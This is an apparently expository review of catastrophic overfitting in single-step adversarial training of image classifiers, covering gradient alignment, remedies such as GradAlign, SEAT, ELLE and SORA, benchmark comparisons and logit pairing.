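Adversarial examples made for a different network caused more errors in the adversarially trained network than examples made with its own gradient. The attack in the third row takes a random step of half the radius before computing a gradient. On the adversarially trained network, this attack was more effective than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the image was a worse guide than a random direction. It was not more effective on the ordinary network.

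Adversarial training had also weakened the perturbations themselves, apart from any resistance it had given the network. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the one-step examples made with the adversarially trained network, compared with 39.2% of those made with the ordinary network.

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training examples from other networks with fixed weights, since the network in training can't weaken those examples. This made two Inception v3 networks more robust to examples transferred from other networks, and raised the 7% ratio to 13% and 18%. Iterative attacks with access to the weights still succeeded about as often as before.

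### The collapse at epoch 23

Tramèr and colleagues examined networks after training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) described how the failure occurs during training, when accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. The paper named this catastrophic overfitting, a term that can mislead because the network has overfitted to the training attack rather than the training images.

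Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tracked its accuracy and gradient alignment on test images. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at a random nearby point had become almost perpendicular to the gradient at the image.

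Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps did. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations fell at the same time as gradient alignment, which confirms that the loss surface had also become more curved in the directions that matter for an attack.

Single-step training works at first because networks start out with well-aligned gradients. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that in a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, alignment is at least 0.5 when the numbers of filters and image patches are very large, and that it is close to 1 at typical radii. Their ResNet-18 started with an alignment of 0.85.

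### One filter that misleads FGSM

The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10/255. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. The network then applies a ReLU to each sum. With only four filters, they could look at each one.

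After the collapse, one of the four resembled a Laplace filter, which detects edges. A common Laplace filter multiplies the central pixel by 8 and subtracts its eight neighbours. The result is zero on a patch of uniform colour. But if each pixel receives independent random noise, the output noise is about 8.5 times as large as the noise in a single pixel (the square root of 64 + 8). A filter that averages the nine pixels would shrink the noise to a third.

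On clean images, the learned filter's output was negative at most positions, so most of its ReLUs were off. Small random noise turned nearly half of them on. A ReLU that is off passes no gradient, so the gradient at the clean image left out most of the filter's effect, even though a slight change in the pixels would restore it.

For a network with only one filter, the alignment between x and x + η has a simple formula:

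cosine = Σ uᵢ²aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ uᵢ²aᵢ · Σ uᵢ²bᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the weight the network gives to position i, aᵢ is 1 if the ReLU there is on at x and 0 if it is off, and bᵢ is defined the same way at x + η. Suppose all the uᵢ are equal, 2% of the ReLUs are on at the clean image and 50% after the noise, and half of that 2% stay on. The cosine is then 0.01/√(0.02 × 0.5), or 0.1.

Setting the Laplace-like filter to zero raised the four-filter network's alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. This is the clearest causal evidence about any collapsed network, but it may not carry over to larger ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

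### When a smaller step does more damage

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, plotted cross-sections of the decision boundary before and after the collapse. After the collapse, a new boundary crossed the FGSM direction, so that a short step changed the network's prediction but the full step did not. They report that Kim, Lee and Lee independently found the same thing.

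A one-dimensional example shows why training would allow this. Let t be the fraction of the full FGSM step, and suppose the loss is 8t(1 − t). The loss starts at 0 with a slope of 8, rises to 2 at the halfway point, and returns to 0 at t = 1, where the linear prediction is 8. FGSM training penalizes only the loss at t = 1, so it ignores the higher loss in between.

Varying the step length during training is not enough to make a network robust to iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues varied it because they had found that training at a fixed radius gave robustness only at that radius, but iterative attacks still reduced their network to 1.5% accuracy. The loss surface must therefore be able to bend in ways that varying the step length does not prevent.

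Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with single-step DeepFool, which sets the length of its step according to the estimated distance to the decision boundary. The network collapsed when the attack's perturbations became too short to do any harm, without a new boundary forming along the attack direction.

### Why a random start helps

Many remedies have been proposed, including GradAlign and *SORA* (2026). The simplest is to start FGSM at a random point in the region. *Fast is better than free* recommends combining this with a step size of 1.25ε, which raised the largest ε at which Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, the network still ended with 0% robust accuracy.

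One explanation for why random starts help was that they make the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM always ends at a corner of the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD and moving every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so this kind of variety isn't needed.

They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. The random offset and the gradient step partly cancel, and clipping removes anything outside the cube, so the typical change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. To check this, they trained with plain FGSM and a step of 7/255. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts and well above the 36.35% with the full step.

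Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results are hard to reconcile with this. They kept the random start but stopped clipping the perturbation, which makes it longer. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training worked up to 11/255. Shortening the step can evidently prevent the collapse, but it can't be the whole reason random starts help.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes instead that random starts help by letting training recover after it has begun to collapse. To test this, the researchers removed the random starts and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust, whereas training with random starts alone failed after about 15,000 batches.

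### The collapse batch by batch

Most of these measurements came once per epoch, too rarely to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights as often as every 25 batches. The settings came from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast adversarial training methods. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21.

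PGD-10 accuracy fell over about 75 batches. During the 200 to 300 batches before the fall, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD direction declined from 0.79 to 0.32, an early warning. In one interval of 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would have missed the collapse.

A weak multi-step attack would have been no better as a monitor. After the cosine declined, robust accuracy measured with three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while PGD-10 broke the network. Three steps can move a pixel only 6/255 from where the attack starts, so this attack can't cross the whole region. But its range was the same before the collapse, so the short range doesn't explain the rise.

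Images failed at different times. About 16% of the validation images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median one. The early failures tended to be images on which the correct class had only a small lead, and images failed in a similar order in a second, independent run. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) similarly reports that networks trained only on images with large gradients collapsed sooner than those trained only on images with small ones. Large-gradient images may be much the same kind of image as the early failures, since the gradient of the cross-entropy tends to be larger when the network is less certain of the correct class.

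Pan also kept a running average of the weights, in which each new set counts for 0.05%. A network with the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 while the current weights collapsed. Pan then tested points on the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. For the pairs saved after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift into the collapsed state and stay there because the training loss hardly changes in that direction.

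The proposed remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added this to a training method that also penalizes differences between the class scores of the clean and the attacked image. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four collapsed with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.45%. Pan notes that zero collapses in four runs is consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

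On plain FGSM training, where the measurements came from, the reset reached only 38.34%, because the running average eventually deteriorates too. Pan attributes this to a steady bias in the drift. If so, something is pushing the weights toward the collapsed state, and drift under random noise can't fully explain the collapse in plain FGSM.

The method above penalizes differences between the scores at the attacked image and those at the clean image. Pan argues that if the penalty instead compares the attacked image with the random point where the attack starts, training can lower it by flattening the surface along the direction in which the attack moves. The network then learns to mask its gradients, which Pan writes destroyed its robustness. The reasoning is plausible, but the published results don't clearly support it. In the paper's table, a run that used the starting point in the penalty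 has 49.85% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than a point below the main method. An older method, which Pan describes as using a similar penalty with a starting point based on earlier gradients, scores 49.89%.

### Data that make a network collapse

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, investigated why the network's loss surface becomes curved. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, with a different pattern for each class, and varied its strength β, the amount by which it changes each pixel. They then trained with FGSM at radii of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the unmodified dataset does not collapse.

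When β was much smaller than ε, the network didn't use the patterns and trained normally. When β was much larger, it could rely on the patterns alone and was robust, because the attack couldn't erase them. When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero. The same intervention caused collapses on other datasets, in a larger network and with ℓ2 perturbations.

At β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the network trained normally used only the added patterns. The network trained with PGD used both the patterns and the original image content, since the patterns alone weren't reliable enough under attack. The network trained with FGSM also used both until about epoch 8, when training collapsed and the network switched to using only the patterns.

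Curvature rose steeply at first under both PGD and FGSM adversarial training. It then levelled off with PGD, but with FGSM it kept growing and ended about 100 times as high. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that a network has to become more nonlinear to combine easy features with harder ones. At some point this nonlinearity makes FGSM ineffective, and without an effective attack in training, the network can drop the harder features.

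They supported this by removing from the original images everything that overlapped with the added patterns, so the network did not need to combine the two. Curvature then stayed low, and training did not collapse in any setting they tried. Training on unmodified CIFAR-10 at 8/255 showed the same rise in curvature before the collapse, but nobody has identified the corresponding easy features in natural images.

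Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also found that the collapsed network loses useful features, specifically those that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Their measure of how much a network uses these features fell to 2.1 after a collapse, compared with 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint of PGD training at the same radius. But networks trained without attacks also score far lower than adversarially trained ones, so the drop may result from the training attack no longer working rather than cause the collapse.

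A good result under PGD doesn't rule out a collapse. In the experiments with added patterns on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PGD couldn't find adversarial examples for some of the collapsed networks, but AutoAttack could. Similarly, Pan's two collapsed runs without the reset kept about 25% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 7.5% under AutoAttack.

### The comparison with backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a network through its training data. The network behaves normally until an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by adding a faint pattern for the correct class to each training image, so that a network learns the patterns instead of the content. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic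 Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM perturbations come to act as weak backdoor triggers, and that the collapsed network processes them along a separate pathway.

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, where FGSM training with random starts ended at 0% accuracy under PGD-10. They averaged the perturbation signs for each class and added a training term that pushed individual perturbations away from their class average, which raised the final accuracy to 34.0%. They also found unusually large weights in the convolutional layers of collapsed networks, and penalizing these outliers gave 36.2%. Fine-tuning collapsed networks on clean images, a common defense against backdoors, made adversarial training work again, but the collapse tended to return.

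The backdoor account would explain why a network can be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues had seen this in 2016. They called it label leaking because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so a network can learn to read the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used one-step attacks that don't need the correct label.

However, higher accuracy on perturbed images is weak evidence of triggers by itself. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed networks, trained on CIFAR-100, correctly classified 39.4% of clean images, 47.4% of FGSM images and 52.4% of images with only the random starting perturbation. Random noise carries no information about the label, yet it raised accuracy more than FGSM did, so the network may simply have adapted to noisy images.

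Researchers also disagree about what the perturbations contain. In Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments, FGSM perturbations partly matched the added class patterns before the collapse and became noisy afterward, even though the network then relied completely on those patterns. Zhao and colleagues found that perturbations for different classes were distinct before the collapse and overlapped after it. They attribute the overlap to a separate pathway that dominates the gradient, and say that the class-specific part is present but weak. The simpler reading is that FGSM has stopped finding anything useful, as Tramèr and colleagues' transfer results suggest.

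### Where the explanations conflict

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues describe the collapse as a shortcut, which implies that the network gains something from it. But Pan found almost no change in the training loss, and no improvement at the collapsed end of the path. Part of the conflict may come from Pan giving the change as a percentage. The training settings include label smoothing, which spreads 40% of the target probability over the classes. If Pan's loss includes it, the loss can't fall below about 1.4, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives 2.3. At a loss of 1.9, a 7.5% change is 0.14, or about a sixth of that range. That may be enough to affect training, so "nearly flat" is a stronger description than the percentage supports.

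It is also unclear whether the damage is confined to a small part of the network. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlying weights form most of the separate pathway, and a single filter was responsible in the one-layer network. But when Pan restored the groups of weights that had changed the most, PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%. It had been 40.9% before the collapse, so the change in Pan's network was evidently spread widely.

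These experiments used different radii, and the collapse may not have the same cause at each. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the fine detail (the high spatial frequencies) from CIFAR-10 images before training. At a radius of 8/255, this prevented the collapse and raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0% to 47.0%. At 16/255, robust accuracy stayed at 0%.

Collapse also depends on the dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw none on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM training with random starts collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. This was the reverse of what they had found on CIFAR-10, but it could be due to chance, because they did not repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, given the computation required.

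## Preventing the collapse by keeping the loss locally linear

FGSM training fails once the gradient at the start of the step no longer predicts the loss at the end. Shortening the step can keep this prediction accurate, and so can penalizing local nonlinearity in the loss. Researchers have tried both, and the results help show whether local linearity is necessary for a one-step attack or only helpful.

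### Shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion derive a formula for how much a random start shortens the perturbation. Each pixel value starts at a random offset between −ε and ε, moves a distance α in the direction of its slope's sign, and stops if it reaches the edge of the cube. Over d pixel values, the average squared length of the result is

d · (ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

At the recommended step of α = 1.25ε, the bracket equals 0.789ε². Its square root is 0.888ε, so the typical change per pixel value is about 7.1/255 when ε is 8/255. Counting directly gives the same answer, because 62.5% of the pixel values reach the edge and the rest are spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε. At α = 2ε, every pixel value reaches the edge, and the perturbation is as long as plain FGSM's.

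Their control experiment, in which plain FGSM did about as well as FGSM with random starts, used a 7/255 step for this reason. To second order, the linearization error grows with the square of the perturbation's length, so a random start should reduce the error by about a fifth. They also tested the effect of length on 512 test images by setting some entries of a perturbation to zero and leaving the others at ε. The linear prediction was more accurate for shorter perturbations, both on an ordinary network and on one trained with PGD.

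Shortening the step limits training to the smaller cube, and it isn't always necessary. N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses random offsets of up to 2ε, takes a step of ε and doesn't clip the result. If the offsets are unrelated to the slopes, the typical change is 1.53ε, or about 12/255. Yet in tests on CIFAR-10, *SORA* reports 43.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM and 42.48% for clipped random starts. Long perturbations evidently don't have to cause a collapse, possibly because a large offset keeps changing the point where the attack computes its gradient, so bending the surface around a single starting point wouldn't defeat the attack.

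### Penalizing changes in the gradient's direction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, leaves the step at its full length and acts on the surface. It adds a penalty on low gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss:

λ · average of [1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))]

Here η is a random point in the allowed region and λ sets the strength. Unlike LLR, GradAlign needs no iterative search.

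The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, so training can't lower GradAlign's penalty just by making the loss less steep, as it can with CURE's. This also means GradAlign can't make a network robust by itself, since the penalty is zero even for a steep loss if it is linear. The FGSM loss has to reduce the slope, while GradAlign keeps FGSM accurate.

GradAlign helps separate the effect of local linearity from that of a small gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM plus one of three penalties: the squared length of the gradient, CURE, or GradAlign. At ε = 8/255, all three prevented the collapse, with robust accuracies of 46.69%, 47.25% and 47.58%, respectively. At 16/255, the gradient-length penalty averaged only 13.64%, with a standard deviation of 11 points across runs, while CURE reached 25.38% and GradAlign 28.88%. At the larger radius,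 then, FGSM training was stable with the penalties that kept the gradient from changing but not with the one that only kept it small.

The main comparison also used CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and no early stopping. Robust accuracy is under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
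| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random starts | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

For perturbations up to 6/255, all the methods performed about equally well. At 16/255, GradAlign was the only single-step method that worked without early stopping. Even two-step training failed in some runs at that size, and adding GradAlign to it raised robust accuracy from 9.92% to 29.80%. FGSM with GradAlign didn't collapse at 32/255 either, but the network was almost useless, with a clean accuracy of 23%.

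AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's robust accuracy, as measured with PGD, by more at the larger radius. At 8/255 it lowered GradAlign's accuracy by 3.0 points, to 44.54%, and that of random starts by 2.3 points, to 42.80%. At 16/255 it lowered GradAlign's from 28.88% to 20.56%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion describe this as the same tendency, but the 8.3-point drop is more than a quarter of the accuracy measured with PGD. They don't give an AutoAttack result for PGD-10 training at 16/255, so it is unclear whether GradAlign makes networks harder for PGD to attack, or whether PGD overestimates robustness this much at 16/255 for any training method.

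The GradAlign penalty has no visible benefit where FGSM training is already stable. On ImageNet, at perturbation sizes of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, plain FGSM training reached 42.1%, 30.6% and 20.6% accuracy under PGD, and FGSM with GradAlign reached 41.4%, 30.5% and 20.3%. This fits the view that GradAlign works by keeping the FGSM attack effective during training and adds little robustness of its own.

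*SORA* in effect repeats the experiment on other architectures by comparing random starts alone with random starts plus GradAlign. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a WideResNet-28 trained with random starts alone had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding the GradAlign penalty raised this to 43.63%. A ResNet-18 averaged 14% without the penalty, with some runs collapsing, and a steady 42.49% with it.

GradAlign's main drawback is that it slows training. Like CURE, it has to differentiate gradients a second time (double backpropagation), so training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

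### Cheaper measures of linearity

Two later penalties measure the loss itself and how far it departs from a straight line. The first comes from Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, who call their method SEAT. They penalize

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ|

where δ is the result of a single attack step. This is the linearization error at one point, whereas LLR searches for the point where the error is largest. The attack step in SEAT climbs the sum of a classification loss and this error, so it looks for points that are both harmful and badly predicted.

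ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement), which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't use gradients in its penalty at all. It picks two random points a and b in the allowed region and a third point c on the line between them, a fraction s of the way from a to b. The penalty is

(ℓ(c) − (1 − s)ℓ(a) − sℓ(b))²

This requires three forward passes and no double backpropagation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same comparison to measure linearity on ImageNet.

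The loss 8t(1 − t), which returns to zero at the end of the FGSM step, shows how the three penalties differ. At t = 1, the linear prediction is 8 and the true loss is 0, so SEAT's error is 8. If t can range from −1 to 1, ELLE's penalty averages about 2.3. The slope has the opposite sign from the slope at t = 0 in a quarter of that range, so GradAlign's penalty averages 0.5. All three therefore penalize the bend that makes FGSM fail. If the loss becomes ten times as large everywhere, SEAT's error rises to 80 and ELLE's penalty to about 230, but GradAlign's stays at 0.5. Training can therefore lower the SEAT and ELLE penalties by shrinking the slope and the curvature together.

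ELLE's dependence on scale causes numerical problems. *SORA* reports that ELLE's penalty could reach around 10²⁰ on WideResNets, where the recommended weights of 4,000 to 20,000 often made the computation overflow.

Li and Yu compared SEAT with plain FGSM and GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. SEAT took 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 1.3 for FGSM and 3.3 for GradAlign. Under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, SEAT kept 49.6% accuracy and GradAlign 46.8%. Under AutoAttack the two were almost equal, at 44.3% and 44.1%. Most of SEAT's lead under PGD thus arose because PGD overestimated SEAT's robustness more than GradAlign's. A variant of SEAT that also keeps the training loss from falling below a set level reached 45.8% under AutoAttack.

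The claim that SEAT matches ten-step training in 3% of the time depends partly on training for fewer epochs. The ten-step method, TRADES, took 13.2 minutes per epoch, and SEAT took about 11% of that. SEAT was also trained for 30 epochs and TRADES for 100. TRADES was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack, at 46.4%. The theoretical argument for SEAT adds little support, because the proof is supposed to bound the error of the linear prediction, but one step replaces the true change in loss with that prediction and so assumes that error is zero.

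### Adapting the step to the surface

*SORA*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adjusts the attack rather than the loss surface. It first describes a network trained with FGSM at 8/255 until it collapsed. Under FGSM at other radii, this network's accuracy was 38.2% at 3/255, 91.3% at 5/255, 58.1% at 9/255 and 41.2% at 17/255. Under PGD, its accuracy was below 0.2% at all four radii. For a network trained with PGD-10, accuracy under FGSM fell steadily as the radius grew.

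They call this erratic pattern epsilon overfitting and attribute it to training with perturbations of a fixed size. Their method, also called SORA, therefore varies the step size. It chooses the size by comparing two gradients that single-step training already computes or can get with little extra computation. The first is the gradient at the random starting point, which the attack needs. The second is the gradient at the perturbed image, where training already backpropagates through the network to update the weights and only has to go one layer further to reach the input.

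The cosine between these gradients is PertAlign. GradAlign's cosine compares the image with a random neighbour, while PertAlign looks along the direction of the attack. For a small step of length α in direction v, the paper proves that

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖²

where h = Hv/‖g‖ and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g. Curvature therefore lowers PertAlign only to the extent that it turns the gradient. Bending along the gradient changes its length and leaves the cosine at 1. This approximation can fail at the step lengths that training uses. In the example 8t(1 − t), the formula gives a PertAlign of 1, but over the full step the slope changes from 8 to −8 and the measured cosine is −1.

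In one FGSM run, PertAlign started to fall at about batch 3775, some 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. GradAlign's cosine and ELLE's error started to move at about the same batch as PertAlign in the paper's appendix, although the paper claims that PertAlign predicts the collapse earlier than other measures. PertAlign's advantage over those two is that it takes less computation. Another proposed warning sign, the share of perturbed images with a lower loss than before the attack, reacted only after the accuracies had separated.

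The step length comes from a quadratic model of the loss along p, the sign of the gradient. Let g′ be the gradient after a step of length α. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ at the start and pᵀg′ at the end, and a quadratic whose slope falls at that rate reaches its maximum at

α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

For the loss 8t(1 − t) and a full step, the ratio of the slopes is −1 and α* is 0.5, where the loss peaks. If the slope doesn't fall, the quadratic has no maximum ahead and SORA uses the longest step it allows, 2ε.

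The algorithm replaces α in this formula's numerator with a constant, 0.02, and uses a running average of the slope ratio from earlier batches to avoid extra passes. At ε = 8/255, the step gets shorter only when the average ratio falls below about 0.68. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*. With these changes, the step is better described as a rule of thumb based on curvature than as the optimal step.

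On CIFAR-10 the rule had little effect, because the step stayed at its maximum except in a few early batches. SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.83%, about the same as N-FGSM's 43.95%, which suggests that the robustness there came from unclipped random perturbations.

The rule had a large effect on PathMNIST, a dataset of small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. At 8/255, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.77% for GradAlign. ELLE reached 34.60%, but took twice as long to train and needed three times the memory. PGD-10 training had by far the highest accuracy, at 50.70%.

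Removing the adaptive step on PathMNIST lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between pixel values lowered it only to 45.35%. These results support the curvature estimate much more than the idea that training needs varied step sizes, which also fits Kurakin and colleagues' experience with varying the radius.

The paper's claim that SORA consistently matches or beats every other fast method is too strong. With a WideResNet trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of reduced ImageNet photographs, SORA scored 14.31% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 16.58%. The comparison with GradAlign on PathMNIST is also incomplete. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.2 to 1.0, found none that worked and concluded that GradAlign's problem was not only a matter of tuning. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used 2.5 on SVHN at the same radius, well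 above that range. ELLE's result makes it unlikely that linearity penalties in general fail on PathMNIST.

### Robustness after linearity is lost

This evidence suggests that preserving linearity can prevent the collapse. Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, tested whether it is also necessary. They trained a small network, with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10 using FGSM at 16/255. With GradAlign, gradient alignment stayed high and robust accuracy didn't decline. Without it, alignment dropped, but robust accuracy under PGD-10 kept rising for a while. Robust accuracy then declined and recovered between about epochs 20 and 60, while alignment remained close to zero.

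They conclude that high local linearity is probably sufficient to prevent the collapse, but not necessary. This must be right in principle, because FGSM can find the exact maximum of a curved loss, as it does in toy (b). But the experiment is weak evidence about real networks. The network was far smaller than those in other studies, the test set had 1,000 images, and PGD-10 was the only attack. When gradients at neighbouring points are almost perpendicular, PGD-10 may also fail to find adversarial examples, so some of the recovery could be gradient masking, which AutoAttack might have exposed.

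They also tested a penalty that pushes the weight matrices of the fully connected layers toward orthogonality, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input. It didn't keep the loss linear, but GradAlign made the weights more orthogonal without targeting them. These results suggest that not every constraint on a layer's sensitivity can replace a penalty on nonlinearity.

In some architectures, the loss may stay locally linear without intervention. In *SORA*'s experiments on CIFAR-10, PertAlign stayed close to 1 in a small vision transformer, and plain FGSM training didn't collapse. It reached 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.21% for two-step training. On PathMNIST, the same architecture fell to 8.02% with plain FGSM, so transformers can also collapse.

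### Rankings under AutoAttack

*FastAT Benchmark*, published in April 2026, compares 21 training methods under the same conditions. They include GradAlign and ELLE but not SEAT or SORA. Each method trained for 100 epochs, three times per dataset, and the benchmark evaluated the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. These are some of the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 |
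|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s |
| FGSM, random starts | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 s |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 2,943 s |

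LIET removes label information during training, and FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training. Neither penalizes nonlinearity directly, yet both beat GradAlign on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 they took less than half the time. GradAlign came 11th on CIFAR-10, 8th on CIFAR-100 and 12th of 20 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it took longer to train (35,944 seconds) than PGD did (28,573). N-FGSM came close to GradAlign on CIFAR-10 in about a third of the time. Preserving linearity prevents the collapse, but other parts of a training method evidently matter more for its final accuracy.

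The benchmark's choice of checkpoints favours methods that collapse. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 because the benchmark can pick a network from before the collapse. This understates GradAlign's benefit, which is that training can run to the end.

ELLE's last place on CIFAR-10 probably comes from a single bad run. Its AutoAttack accuracy has a standard deviation of 25.27 points over three runs, which fits two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. If the two good runs were also about equal under the other attacks, the bad run's accuracy was about 47% under PGD-10, 42% under PGD-20 and 37% under PGD-50. Under PGD-10, this network would then have looked only slightly worse than the others, even though it got almost nothing right under AutoAttack. ELLE checks linearity only between random points, so the loss surface could have been nearly linear there but sharply curved in the directions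 an attack follows.

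## Logit pairing: a defense that made the loss surface harder to attack

GradAlign and ELLE measure how the gradient or the loss changes between nearby points. Logit pairing, an older family of penalties, uses only the network's outputs at separate points and does not constrain its behavior between them. In 2018 logit pairing seemed to give the best robustness yet measured on ImageNet. By the end of that year, two other research groups had found that most of the robustness they tested disappeared when PGD took more steps or started from more points.

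### Three penalties on the class scores

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three penalties on a network's logits, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Here f(x) is the list of logits at input x, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

- Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) adds λ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² to the loss of adversarial training, where x̃ is the adversarial example that the training attack makes from x.
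- Clean logit pairing (CLP) adds λ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² to the ordinary loss, where x and x′ are two random training images, usually from different classes.
- Logit squeezing (LSQ) adds a penalty on the length of f(x) to the ordinary loss.

CLP and LSQ don't use an attack during training, so they take little more computation than ordinary training. Both worked best with random Gaussian noise added to the training images. Kannan and colleagues included CLP only to measure how much of ALP's benefit came from the pairing itself, and were surprised by how well CLP worked.

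These looked like smoothness penalties for two reasons. If x̃ were the allowed point where the logits differ most from those at x, a small ALP penalty would mean that the logits change little anywhere in the allowed region. A network that gives small logits and still classifies noisy images correctly also seems unlikely to react sharply to a small perturbation.

But x̃ is only the point that the training attack found. If the logits change sharply on the way to x̃ and then return to their original values, the ALP penalty is zero. Random noise is unlikely to point in the unusual directions that an attacker looks for. CLP compares random pairs of images instead of nearby points. The average squared distance between the logits of two random images is twice the logits' total variance over the dataset, so CLP penalizes the overall spread of the logits. Dividing every logit by 10 reduces this penalty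 by a factor of 100 without changing which inputs are adversarial.

The main claim was that an Inception v3 network trained with ALP kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of radius 16/255 that aimed at a particular wrong class, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images and 1.5% for the best earlier defense. Kannan and colleagues tested the other two penalties on smaller datasets. LSQ kept 86.4% on MNIST, where adversarial training kept 93.2%, and CLP kept 39.1% on SVHN, where adversarial training kept 44.4%.

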